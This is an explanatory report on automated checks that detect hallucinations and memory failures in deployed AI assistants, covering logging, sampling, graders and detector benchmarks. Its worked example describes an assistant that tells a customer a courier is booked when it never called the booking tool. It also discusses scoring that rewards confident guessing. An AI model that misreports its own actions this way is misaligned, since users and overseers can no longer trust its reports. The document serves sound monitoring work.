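# Detecting hallucinations and memory failures in deployed AI assistants through automated checks

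## What hallucinations and memory failures are, and what a check can compare them with

AI assistants run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and so can write an answer to almost any question. Companies use these assistants as customer chatbots, as systems that answer from a set of documents, and as agents, which call software tools to do tasks such as booking a delivery or editing a file. A hallucination is a statement that an assistant presents as sound even though it is false or is not supported by the assistant's sources or the conversation. A memory failure is an error in saving, updating, retrieving or using earlier information. It covers forgetting a fact, inventing one, relying on an old version, and bringing one up where it does not belong. Many errors are both hallucinations and memory failures. For example, an assistant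 that retrieves an old address will usually state it with full confidence.

A busy assistant has far more conversations than its operator's staff can read. Operators therefore run automated checks on its production output, meaning what it says and does with real users rather than on a test set. The checks use very different methods, but each compares the output with something else, and what it compares the output with determines which errors it can find.

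### One conversation, six faulty statements

Suppose a customer named Dana writes to the assistant of a British online kitchen shop. Her kettle leaks from the base, and she wants to return it. She also asks whether a new one would work in her sister's flat in Chicago. The assistant has the shop's returns page, a tool for booking couriers, and a memory store, which is a set of notes about each customer kept between conversations. One note still lists Dana's home as Leeds, although she mentioned in the spring that she had moved to Bristol.

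Over the next few messages, the assistant makes six claims. A claim is a single statement that a reader can judge true or false on its own.

| What the assistant told Dana | What is wrong | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Mains voltage in the United States is 230 volts, so the kettle will work | False in the world (it is about 120) | An outside reference |
| The refund will arrive within three working days | The returns page gives no time | The returns page |
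| The guarantee covers the broken lid she described | She described a leaking base | Her first message |
| A courier is booked for Thursday | The assistant never called the booking tool | The log of tool calls |
| The courier will collect from Leeds | The memory is outdated | The spring conversation, or Dana |
| Return postage costs £4.99 | The shop dropped the charge last month and left the page unchanged | The shop's current prices |

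A claim is grounded if the material the assistant was given supports it, whether or not the claim is true. The postage claim is grounded but false. The returns page does give £4.99, so a check against that page would pass the claim every time. The refund claim may well be the reverse. If the shop's bank really does pay out in two days, the claim is true, but nothing the assistant was given supported it. The Leeds claim is also grounded but false, and a check against the saved note in the memory store would pass it because the two agree.

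### Every check needs a reference

Researchers have disagreed for years about what to call a hallucination, largely because they were comparing models' output with different references. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is shown a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries would mark that reply as an error because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general knowledge would mark it correct.

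They propose that the evaluator write down three things: a reference that settles what counts as true, which part of that reference the model had access to, and a rule for which source takes precedence when two conflict. Each claim in an answer is then true, false or unknown, and the answer counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. Dana's £4.99 is true if the reference is the returns page and false if it is the shop's current prices, even though the assistant is the same in both cases.

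Liu and colleagues do not count a claim that comes out as unknown as a hallucination, so their definition would exclude the three-day refund. Most operators of a document-answering system would want to catch that claim, because a customer will expect the shop to honor it. An older pair of terms covers this case. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, use "intrinsic" for output that contradicts the source and "extrinsic" for output that adds something that cannot be verified from the source. In their example of an extrinsic hallucination, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, which may be accurate but does not appear in the reference text. They also separate factuality errors, which conflict with real-world facts, from faithfulness errors, which depart from the user's instructions or the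 supplied text, or make the answer logically inconsistent.

For agents, the reference is often the state of a computer system. In one of Liu and colleagues' cases, a payment page has a button marked "Confirm Payment", but the agent says it will click "Submit", a button that does not exist. They count this as a hallucination because the agent is wrong about what is on the page. An agent that reads the page correctly and then chooses a poor action has made a planning error, which a hallucination check should not flag. The distinction matters because the two kinds of error need different fixes, but it can be hard to make in a long task. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, find that agents can go wrong in reasoning, execution, perception, memorization and communication with other agents, and that an error in an intermediate step can spread and build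 up before the agent gives a final answer.

The references open to an operator fall into a few families, and each has its own blind spot.

- **Supplied material**, such as documents, tool results and the conversation itself, exposes the broken lid, the missing courier and the unsupported refund date. It cannot expose an error that the material contains.
- **Outside sources** can correct the voltage. They hold nothing about Dana's kettle, and Alansari and Luqman note that methods of this kind depend heavily on the quality of the source.
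- **The model's own other answers, or its internal states**, need no source at all. When OpenAI staff asked a popular chatbot for the title of one researcher's dissertation, it gave three different titles, all wrong, and the disagreement alone was a warning. An error that the model repeats with confidence gives no such warning.
- **The memory record** exposes a reply that ignores or distorts a saved note. It passes a reply that faithfully repeats a bad one.
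- **A person's reaction** catches Leeds at once, since Dana knows where she lives. She probably does not know American mains voltage, and she will learn about the courier on Thursday.

Many checks use an LLM grader, a language model instructed to judge another model's answer. The grader still needs something to compare the answer with. If its instructions don't include a document or a log, it relies on what it learned in training, which may contain the same mistake as the answer.

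### The parts of an assistant's memory

A language model by itself retains nothing between replies. The software around it resends the conversation each time, and the model works from whatever fits in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Models can still fail to use facts that are in the window, and they recall a given detail less reliably as the amount of text grows.

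Long conversations therefore get shortened. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide for developers from the AI company Anthropic, describes "compaction", in which a model summarizes the conversation so far and the software replaces the conversation with the summary. In the guide's test, an agent read eight invented review papers of about 41,000 tokens each, and most of what it had read shrank to a summary of some 2,800 tokens. A search of the summary for three facts central to the task and three figures from appendix tables found all of the central facts and none of the figures. The search was a plain text match for strings as short as "18", so the hits are weaker evidence than the misses, and six hand-picked details can show that information was lost but not how often that happens. Another method, which needs less computation, deletes old tool results and keeps only a record of each call.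 The agent can then call the tool again, but it may instead work from what is left.

The memory store holds information that should outlast the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the first version of ChatGPT's memory, from 2024, wrote notes only during a chat and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember something. A background process now goes through past chats and updates the notes over time, so that a trip to Singapore planned for July is later recorded as a past trip. As an example of the older failure, OpenAI describes a user who has returned home, asks for take-out, and gets a list of places open at 5 a.m. in Singapore.

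A stored note can affect a reply only after it is loaded into the model's context window, and systems load notes selectively. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every response, and that the memory summary users can read may leave out things the system draws on. Anthropic's documentation says that its coding agent, Claude Code, keeps a file of notes from earlier sessions but loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes. So finding a fact in the store is poor evidence that the model had it when it wrote the reply.

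Errors can occur when a system extracts a memory from a conversation, updates it, retrieves it or answers from it, which are the steps that *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes. In one of the paper's examples, a user writes that a new fascination with parrots has made them reconsider an old dislike, but the system saves "dislikes parrots". In another, the user reports that their health has worsened to "Poor", but the record stays at "Good".

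*MemFail* (2026) describes a subtler loss, in which "deathly allergic to peanuts" is saved as "allergic to peanuts". It also describes the opposite of a stale note, in which a system doesn't save that Dan likes burgers because it has already saved that he likes pizza. Outright invention seems to be rarer than omission when memories are saved. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) reports that its own system left something out in about 8% of memory updates, and distorted or invented something in well under 1%. The paper explains that saving involves compression, whereas distortion and invention require the system to write something wrong.

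An assistant can give a wrong answer even when its memory system has saved the correct information. *MemTrace* (2026) describes a user whose count of bird species had gone from 27 to 32. The system had saved both numbers but retrieved the old one. *STALE* (2026) tested models on 400 scenarios where later events implicitly invalidate a saved fact, and found that a model may recognize a memory as outdated and still fail to act on the new information. These failures all look like the same wrong reply to the user, so some tests examine a memory system stage by stage.

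### Precision, recall, false alarms and the base rate

Four numbers describe how well a check does. Take 1,000 invented answers, of which 50 contain an error.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an error | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all answers that contain an error, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Recall is the share of errors that the check flags, 40 in 50, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of answers without an error that the check flags, 95 in 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that contain an error, 40 in 135, or about 30%.

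Most people find the last figure surprisingly low for a check that catches four errors in five. The reason is that sound answers outnumber bad ones by nineteen to one, so a modest rate of false alarms among them swamps the true hits. With recall *r*, false alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*,

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If the base rate falls to 1% and the check stays the same, precision drops to about 7%. At a base rate of 20%, precision rises to 67%. Precision measured on a test set where half the items are errors is therefore nearly useless for predicting precision in production, where the base rate must be measured separately. The error rate also depends on whether claims or answers are counted. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with ten claims has an 18% chance of containing an error.

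### Why the errors are confident, and why the logs stay quiet

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace hallucinations to two stages of a model's development. The first is the initial training, which teaches a model to predict text. A model can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so a model that has seen a birthday once or never may produce a plausible but wrong date. Under simplified assumptions, they prove that the error rate on such arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong, even when the training text contains no errors. This result does not explain why models also invent book and article references, since published works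 tend to appear many times, and they suggest that poor internal representation may be the cause.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual scoring discourages it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. If each error instead loses *L* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is better than abstaining only when *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

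OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on a set of factual questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Ranked by accuracy, the model with almost three times as many wrong answers comes out ahead.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025. Each model generated two answers and abstained if they disagreed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%. Judging from its scores, wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to about 14%, but a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When the question stated how errors would count, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested. This is good evidence that the scoring rule changes which system looks better. The experiment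 did not test whether models trained and selected under a different rule would hallucinate less for real users.

Human raters reinforce this tendency. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate answers during training often prefer a confident, fluent reply to a hedged one, and models learn to supply it. Whether hallucination can be eliminated is disputed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, while OpenAI maintains that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. The two positions are probably compatible, since a model that declines to answer has failed to match the truth without stating anything false. However, Liu and colleagues observe that a web agent unaware of a button still fails its task if it honestly reports that it is stuck.

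Operators can have trouble spotting a wrong sentence because the assistant produces it by the same process as a right one. Ordinary software often raises an error when it fails, and so do assistants in some cases. He notes that when a conversation outgrows a 200,000-token window, the system rejects the next request and the task stops. With a million-token window, the same agent finishes normally but recalls early documents less well. Dana's conversation would appear in the shop's logs as a series of successfully completed requests, with no entry for the courier that nobody booked.

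## Recording conversations and choosing which answers to check

A check compares text, so a log that lists only completed requests can't support one. To check Dana's conversation, the shop would have to store the following with each answer.

| What to store | What someone can then find out |
|---|---|
| Retrieved passages, word for word as the model received them | Whether the returns page gave a refund time |
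| Tool calls, with their arguments and results | Whether the assistant booked a courier |
| Memories the model received, each with its source message and date | Where "Leeds" came from, and how old it was |
| Memories the system wrote, changed or deleted | Whether it ever saved the move to Bristol |
| Summaries that replaced older text, and the text they replaced | Whether the leaking base was still in the context window |
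| Versions of the model, the instructions and the surrounding software | Whether the errors began with a particular release |

Standard monitoring tools leave most of this out unless the operator asks for it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for how programs record their activity, advises tools not to capture instructions, user messages or answers by default. Recording tool results and retrieved documents is also optional, and an operator who turns on document recording may get only an identifier and a relevance score for each document. The standard does distinguish the model a program requested from the model that answered. According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), the standard now covers memory operations but had no official release as of late August 2026. Because it is still changing, an operator should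 record which version its tools follow.

### What a missing passage hides

Eom and Biswas, in *Detect hallucinations in your RAG LLM applications with Datadog LLM Observability*, show an answer that gives a flat $50 fee for returning a couch, although the passage supplied to the assistant lists $200. A grader that has both texts can flag the contradiction.

If the log holds only the question, the answer and the document's identifier, the grader has nothing to compare the $50 with. Since $50 is a reasonable fee for returning a couch, the grader will probably pass the answer. If a customer then complains and an engineer opens the page and finds a $200 fee, the engineer still can't tell what went wrong. The model may have misread the page, which would call for a better prompt or model. The page may have listed $50 that day, in which case the assistant reported it correctly. Or the search software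 may have cut the passage off before the fee, so that the model guessed. Logging the passage as the model received it would show which of these happened.

A passage can also be in the log without reaching the grader. *Hallucination detection for LLM apps*, a guide from the monitoring software vendor Langfuse, warns that Langfuse's graders receive only the record of the step they are attached to. If the software files the passage under the search step and the operator attaches the grader to the answer step, the grader still returns verdicts, but without using the passage. Langfuse lets operators preview the grader's instructions filled in with real data, which should show that the passage is missing. Operators can also plant a few obvious contradictions and check whether the grader flags them.

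### Memories, summaries and versions

The log has to keep each change to the memory store as a separate entry. If Dana complains and the system replaces "Leeds" with "Bristol", the store no longer contains the evidence for the bad reply. Documentation from Latitude, another monitoring vendor, lists the operations to record, including creating, updating, searching and deleting. A delete command without a record identifier wipes the whole store, which would be hard to reconstruct from the replies alone.

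The conversation history kept by an application may also differ from what the model saw. Anthropic's servers can delete old tool results (*Context editing*) and summarize conversations (*Compaction*), while the application may still hold the full text. An operator can read Anthropic's summary, but OpenAI's equivalent returns an encrypted item that its guide calls "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". If the operator keeps the original messages, a check can still show that an answer contradicts them, but not whether the summary omitted the fact or the model failed to use it.

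A 2026 bug at Anthropic shows why it matters to record the context as it was sent to the model. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company changed its coding agent on March 26 to delete old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. The agent continued working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. A transcript of the visible messages would not have shown that this reasoning was missing. The bug got through code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

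Two other changes made the diagnosis harder. Anthropic had lowered the agent's default reasoning effort on March 4, and on April 16 it added an instruction to keep replies short, which lowered scores on one coding test by 3%. Each change reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. An operator that stores the software version, settings and instructions with every answer can compare error rates before and after each change.

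### Before or after delivery

An inline check runs before the user sees the answer and can hold it back, but the user has to wait for it to finish. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) timed five "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of verdicts and attach a probability to each. The decision models took 0.22 to 0.62 seconds per answer, compared with 1.6 to 2.6 seconds for a large general model, gpt-6-sol, and cost 0.5% to 10% as much. The best decision model matched gpt-6-sol at finding claims that a supplied document contradicts or does not support. It was 4 to 8 percentage points worse at finding contradictions within an answer and breaches of the user's instructions.

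Many assistants display an answer while the model is still writing it, which complicates an inline check. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* offers two modes. In synchronous mode, the software holds each piece of text until it has scanned it. In asynchronous mode, the user sees the text immediately and the software blocks whatever follows once it finds a problem, by which time the user may have read the bad sentence. (Some detectors score individual words as the model produces them; the next section covers these.)

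A check that runs after the reply adds no delay, so it can use a slower grader or a person. It can also use evidence that arrives after the reply, such as Dana's next message saying that she moved to Bristol. It can't stop a wrong answer from reaching the user, but it may still prevent the harm. Eom and Biswas's tool flags errors within minutes and records the affected user, so the shop could book Dana's courier long before Thursday. When an agent is about to send a payment or delete a file, the check has to run before the tool call, because a warning minutes later may be useless.

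False alarms also do more harm when the check runs inline. gpt-6-sol wrongly flagged 28.8% of sound document-based answers, so an operator that held back every flagged answer would withhold more than a quarter of the good ones. After delivery, the same mistakes would only take up reviewers' time. Most operators will probably want a narrow inline check for errors that do immediate damage and a broader check afterwards.

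### Random samples, risky samples and weights

Running a costly grader on all traffic may exceed the budget, so an operator may check only a sample. In a simple random sample, every answer has the same chance of selection, so the share of errors in the sample estimates the share in all traffic. Langfuse advises grading 5 to 10% of traffic to follow the trend. However, the accuracy of the estimate depends mainly on how many answers the operator checks, not on the percentage. Five percent of 1,000 daily answers is 50, which would contain about two errors a day at an error rate of 4%, too few to show whether the rate is rising. Five percent of a million daily answers is 50,000, far more than the operator needs to follow the trend.

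Sampling by risk finds more errors for the same effort. One of Langfuse's free screens flags any answer that contains a number missing from the supplied documents. It would catch Dana's "230 volts", assuming the shop's pages don't contain that number. It would miss "three working days" because it checks only digits, and it would also pass the outdated £4.99. It flags some correct answers too, such as when the model has correctly added two figures. Despite these errors, the screen is good enough for choosing which answers to check more closely.

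The error rate among those answers says little about traffic as a whole. To estimate the overall rate, the operator must also sample from the answers that the screen did not flag, and give each error a weight of one divided by its probability of selection. Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 answers in a week and reviewers read 500 from each group (or stratum):

| Group | Answers | Reviewed | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors |
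|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the screen | 10,000 | 500 | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Not flagged | 90,000 | 500 | 10 | 180 | 1,800 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 110 | | 3,800 |

The unweighted rate is 110 in 1,000, or 11%. The weighted estimate is 3,800 in 100,000, or 3.8%. In general, if answer *i* had probability *πᵢ* of selection and there are *N* answers in all,

estimated error rate = (1/*N*) × the sum of 1/*πᵢ* over the errors found.

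A simple random sample of 1,000 answers would have contained only about 38 errors. Both designs give a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so in this case the operator finds almost three times as many errors without losing accuracy. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the unflagged group, where each error found represents 180 answers.

The table also gives an estimate of the screen's recall, 2,000 in 3,800, or about 53%. An operator that reviewed only flagged answers would miss the other 1,800 errors, and weighting could not correct for this because unflagged answers had no chance of selection. User-reported conversations have a related problem, because nobody knows the probability that a user reports an error. These estimates assume that the reviewers judge correctly; the section on measuring checks explains how to correct for their mistakes.

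Stored fields, such as server type, can also define the groups to sample from. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault in August 2025 that sent about 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong type of server. A random sample of 1,000 requests would have included about eight of these, some with good answers. Equal samples from each type of server would have been far more likely to reveal the fault. The fault also tended to affect the same users repeatedly, because follow-up messages usually went to the same server. When errors cluster like this, 1,000 answers from 50 conversations provide less information than 1,000 answers from separate conversations. Checking for memory failures still requires whole conversations, and often earlier ones as well.

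### Cascades of checks

In a cascade, a cheap check reads every answer and passes the suspicious ones to a costly check. If the operator counts an error as caught only when both checks flag it,

total recall = *r*₁ × *r*₂,

where *r*₁ is the cheap check's recall and *r*₂ is the costly check's recall on the errors that reach it. Liu, Xue and colleagues' results for document-based answers can supply the numbers. One cheap model, pplx, missed 31.5% of errors and wrongly flagged 3.2% of sound answers. The large model missed only 5.9%. Their recalls are therefore 68.5% and 94.1%, and the product is about 64%. With 10,000 answers, a base rate of 5% and the prices in the paper, the results would be roughly as follows.

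| | Errors caught, of 500 | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| pplx alone | 343 | 304 | $0.34 |
| gpt-6-sol alone | 471 | 2,736 | $41 |
| Cascade | 322 | 88 | $3 |

The cascade row is based on the assumption that the two models make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely. They often catch the same errors and may wrongly flag the same sound answers. Total recall must lie between 62.6% and 68.5% whatever the overlap. The number of false alarms is less certain and could be as high as 304.

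The cascade can't catch errors that its first stage misses, so an operator should set that stage to flag answers even on weak suspicion. Suppose a looser setting caught 95% of errors and wrongly flagged 40% of sound answers. Total recall would rise to about 89% and the cost to about $18, still less than half the cost of using the large model on everything.

Another arrangement flags an answer if either check flags it, so the large model reads only the answers that the cheap check has not flagged. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) gives the recall for checks that err independently as 1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂), which here is about 98%. The false alarm rate also rises, to about 31%, and the large model still has to read most of the answers. In either arrangement, the average cost per answer is the sum of each check's price times the share of answers that reach it. In the paper's test, a free first check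 settled 57% of cases, and the cascade cost about 72% as much as running every check on every answer.

Liu, Xue and colleagues tested a third design, in which the best cheap model decides most cases and hands only those where it is least confident to the large model. On document-based answers and two kinds of factual error, this design matched or beat the large model's balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of sound answers passed) at 1 to 3% of its cost. They chose the handover rates on the same data they used to report results, but a test on held-out portions lowered the scores by at most about half a point. Handing cases over barely helped with contradictions within an answer or breaches of instructions, where the models' confidence was a poorer guide to their mistakes.

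An operator can also choose which check to use before running any. *HalluScan* (2026) predicts the risk from features such as the question's complexity and subject, and sends 40% of questions to a cheap classifier. The rest go to methods that generate several answers and compare them. This cut the average cost by a factor of about 1.7, but the chance of ranking a faulty answer as riskier than a sound one fell from about 69% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. The saving does not seem worth the worse ranking, since the full method was already weak.

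### Limits on keeping and reading conversations

The conversation records used for checking contain people's addresses, health problems and complaints. OpenTelemetry doesn't capture text by default because of this sensitivity, storage costs and regulation. For production systems where this is a concern, it recommends storing the text separately and putting only a reference in the ordinary log, so that an engineer who can see response times can't automatically read Dana's messages. Wang advises that, before turning recording on, operators decide what to filter, where copies may go, how long to keep them and who may retrieve them. The decision about where copies may go also covers the grader if another company hosts it.

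These limits can slow the discovery of faults. During the 2025 incident, Anthropic's privacy controls restricted engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not reported as feedback, so engineers could not examine the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs. The company said it would build better tools for investigating reports without weakening privacy. If staff can read only the conversations that users report, their sample leaves out errors that users never noticed, and an automated grader may be the only check on the unreported conversations.

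If the shop deletes conversations after 30 days but keeps its memory notes indefinitely, the note about Leeds will outlast the message in which Dana mentioned Bristol, and no check will be able to show that the note is wrong. Storing a short source quotation and a date with each note helps trace what the system saved, but not what it failed to save. Deletions also have to apply to the change log, because if Dana asks the shop to forget her address, an old entry reading "saved: Leeds" still contains it.

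Masking personal details before storage reduces exposure, but it can also hide the error. If the software replaces both "Leeds" and "Bristol" with "[city]", the courier's address and Dana's message appear to agree. Using a distinct label for each city, and the same one each time it appears, hides the names but preserves the mismatch between "[city 1]" and "[city 2]".

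## Checking an answer against its documents, tool results and action log

A groundedness check compares an answer with the material the assistant had when writing it. For a system that answers questions from documents, that material is mostly retrieved passages. For an agent, it also includes the log of tool calls and their results.

### From an answer to a score

A full check has five steps.

1. Split the answer into claims.
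2. Rewrite each claim so that a reader can understand it alone.
3. Find the passages that bear on it.
4. Decide whether those passages support the claim, contradict it or don't address it.
5. Combine the verdicts on the claims into a verdict on the answer.

The usual score is

groundedness = supported claims / all claims.

Suppose Dana asks what to do about her leaking kettle, and the shop's help pages tell customers to unplug a leaking kettle and stop using it.

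| In the answer | Claim as checked | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "It has a two-year guarantee" | Dana's kettle has a two-year guarantee | Supported |
| "which covers this" | The guarantee covers leaks from the base | Supported |
| "You'll need your order number" | Dana needs her order number to make a claim | Supported |
| "We can replace it or refund you" | The shop offers a replacement or a refund | Supported |
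| "It's fine to use until then" | The leaking kettle is safe to use until collection | Contradicted |

The answer scores 80%. Adding five correct claims about packaging would raise the score to 90% without making the answer any safer. Another answer might give the right safety advice but score 60% because it includes two unsupported remarks about the kettle's popularity. An operator that flags everything below 70% would flag this harmless answer and pass the dangerous one.

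The operator could instead flag any answer with a contradicted claim, but longer answers would then raise more false alarms. If the check wrongly rejects 3% of sound claims, and its errors are independent, it will flag 26% of answers that contain ten sound claims. A reasonable compromise is to keep the separate verdicts and apply the strict rule only to claims about safety, money and completed actions.

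Mistakes in the early steps affect the verdict. If the rewriting step replaces "it" with the wrong product, the check may correctly reject a claim the assistant never made. If the search misses the right passage, a sound claim looks unsupported.

### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier is a small model trained to estimate whether a passage entails a claim, meaning that the claim follows from the passage. It does only the fourth step, so other software has to supply the claims and passages.

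*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) tested a classifier called MiniCheck on RAGTruth, a benchmark in which people marked the unsupported words in answers from six language models. The test set has 2,700 answers, 34.9% of which contain an error. MiniCheck's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random faulty answer as riskier than a random sound one, was 0.663, where guessing gives 0.5. This is about the same as the 0.664 from ranking the answers by length alone.

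This is a poor result, but MiniCheck appears to have scored each answer as a whole, so the test probably understates how well an entailment classifier can do when it checks each claim separately against well-chosen passages. MiniCheck took 131 milliseconds per answer on an old graphics card.

### Token-level detectors and HaluGate

A token-level detector reads the sources, the question and the answer together, and labels each token of the answer as supported or unsupported. Software then merges neighboring unsupported tokens into a span, so a reviewer can go straight to an error such as a wrong number. This design doesn't require splitting the answer into claims or rewriting them.

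LettuceDetect is a widely reused detector of this kind, trained on RAGTruth's training answers. On the same 2,700 test answers, Rathmayr and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.864 and an F1 of 0.792 for its large version, which took 81 milliseconds per answer on a data-center graphics card. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so it is high only when both are high.

vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* describes HaluGate, a pipeline built around such a detector by developers of vLLM, which is open-source software for running language models. In their example, a tool returns that the Eiffel Tower was built in 1887–1889 and is 330 meters tall, and the assistant replies that it was built in 1950 and is 500 meters tall. (They call this an "extrinsic" hallucination, the reverse of the usage introduced earlier.) HaluGate works as follows.

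1. A classifier reads the user's prompt and decides whether it calls for facts. If not, as with a poem, an opinion or a coding question, the answer passes unchecked. This takes about 12 milliseconds.
2. If the prompt calls for facts but no tool results are available, HaluGate marks the answer as unverified.
3. If there are tool results, the detector marks each token that it rates at least 80% likely to be unsupported.
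4. An entailment model compares each marked span with the tool results. It drops the flag if they support the span. Otherwise it rates the span as unverifiable (severity 2) or contradicted (severity 4).

The operator can then block the answer, add a visible warning, or pass the details to other software in the response's headers.

According to vLLM, the detector alone has an F1 of 59%, misses nearly half of hallucinations, and is wrong in a third of its flags. The second stage can't recover what the first one missed, so the whole pipeline can't catch much more than half of all hallucinations. vLLM gives no accuracy figure for the two stages together.

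The classifier that decides whether to check an answer is correct for 96.4% of validation prompts. However, its training prompts came either from question-answering sets or from creative writing, code and opinion requests, and these two groups are probably easier to tell apart than real customer messages. The classifier also reads only the prompt. "Please send my kettle back" isn't a factual question, but the reply may include a collection date, a fee and a refund time. A shop would probably do better to check every answer that draws on a document or a tool.

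vLLM puts the total delay at 76 to 162 milliseconds. The lower figure is the sum of the components' median times and the upper one the sum of their 99th percentiles. Long sources take longer, at about 125 milliseconds for detection alone with 4,000 tokens and 365 with 16,000. vLLM also reports a 72.2% saving from skipping non-factual prompts in traffic where they make up about 35%. If those prompts cost as much to check as the others, skipping them would save at most about 35%, so the larger figure is hard to interpret.

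Letting coding questions through is also questionable, because code can contain checkable errors. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) had a language model insert small errors into correct answers about code, tool output and documents. One such error was a call to `torch.cuda.set_active_device`, which doesn't exist. They scored each detector on how well the characters it marked overlapped with the inserted errors. On code, LettuceDetect-large had an F1 of 0.17, and the better of two very large general models reached 0.22. A model with only 2 billion parameters that was trained on this kind of data reached 0.60. The same procedure produced its training and test errors, so part of its lead may come from familiarity with those kinds of errors. But it also did well on RAGTruth's naturally occurring errors, with an F1 of 0.818 for whole answers.

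### LLM graders with a rubric

An LLM grader can do most of the five steps in one or two calls. *Detecting hallucinations with LLM-as-a-judge* (Biswas and Vernier) describes the grader used by the monitoring company Datadog. Following a rubric, the grader lists every disagreement between the answer and the context, quotes both texts, and labels each disagreement as a contradiction or an unsupported claim. It can also use the label "agreement" if it compares the quotes and finds that they agree after all. Ordinary code then reads the completed rubric and makes the final decision.

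The grader first fills in the rubric as free text, and a smaller model then converts the result into a fixed format. Biswas and Vernier separate these steps because strict formatting can make a model's reasoning worse. Their prompt also calls the context "expert advice" and the answer a "candidate answer", so that the grader treats the context as the authority.

They compared this design with a prompt from another company, Patronus AI, and with Lynx, a model Patronus trained for the task. Both prompts ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The last two columns below are calculated from the published precision and recall, using RAGTruth's base rate of 34.9%.

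| Grader on RAGTruth | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarm rate | Precision at a 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datadog's prompt | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.810 | 12% | 27% |
| Patronus's prompt | 0.905 | 0.681 | 0.777 | 4% | 48% |
| Lynx (8 billion parameters) | 0.637 | 0.861 | 0.733 | 26% | 15% |

Datadog's prompt has the best F1 on RAGTruth. If only 5% of answers contained errors, Patronus's prompt would have the higher F1, because false alarms lower F1 more when most answers are sound. It would still miss about a third of the errors, so the choice depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with the time reviewers spend on false alarms. Patronus's prompt also scored slightly higher on HaluBench (0.862 against 0.844), a set of 14,900 answers. A language model created the faulty ones by altering correct answers.

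A newer model would probably improve these results, but gpt-6-sol's results in the previous section suggest that false alarms may remain a problem. Datadog didn't publish how long its grader takes, but according to vLLM, a GPT-4 grader takes two to five seconds.

Small models are faster, but they can be poor graders when just asked for a verdict. Rathmayr and colleagues used a single untuned prompt to ask four of them whether any part of an answer was unsupported, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.728. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) reports better results with prompts chosen on training data. The best of its nine small graders, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 0.909, 0.859 and 0.786 on three datasets. The two papers used different models and test sets, so the gap can't be attributed to the prompts alone.

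### How the methods compare on the same answers

Rathmayr and colleagues propose a fourth method, the grounding probe. A language model reads the sources, the question and the answer but writes nothing. A simple classifier, trained on 15,090 labeled answers, then estimates the risk from the model's internal activations. With the same 3-billion-parameter model, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.879, compared with 0.661 when they asked the model for a verdict. The model that reads the answer can be different from the one that wrote it, so the method also works for assistants whose internals are secret.

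All of these results are for RAGTruth's test answers.

| Check | AUROC | F1 | Delay per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck (entailment classifier) | 0.663 | 0.577 | 131 ms, old hardware |
| LettuceDetect-large (token-level detector) | 0.864 | 0.792 | 81 ms |
| Kovács and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter detector | Not given | 0.818 | Not given |
| Datadog's rubric on GPT-4o | Not given | 0.810 | Not given |
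| Qwen2.5 3B asked for a verdict | 0.661 | 0.239 | 41 ms |
| Probe on a 14-billion-parameter model | 0.894 | 0.763 | 198 ms |
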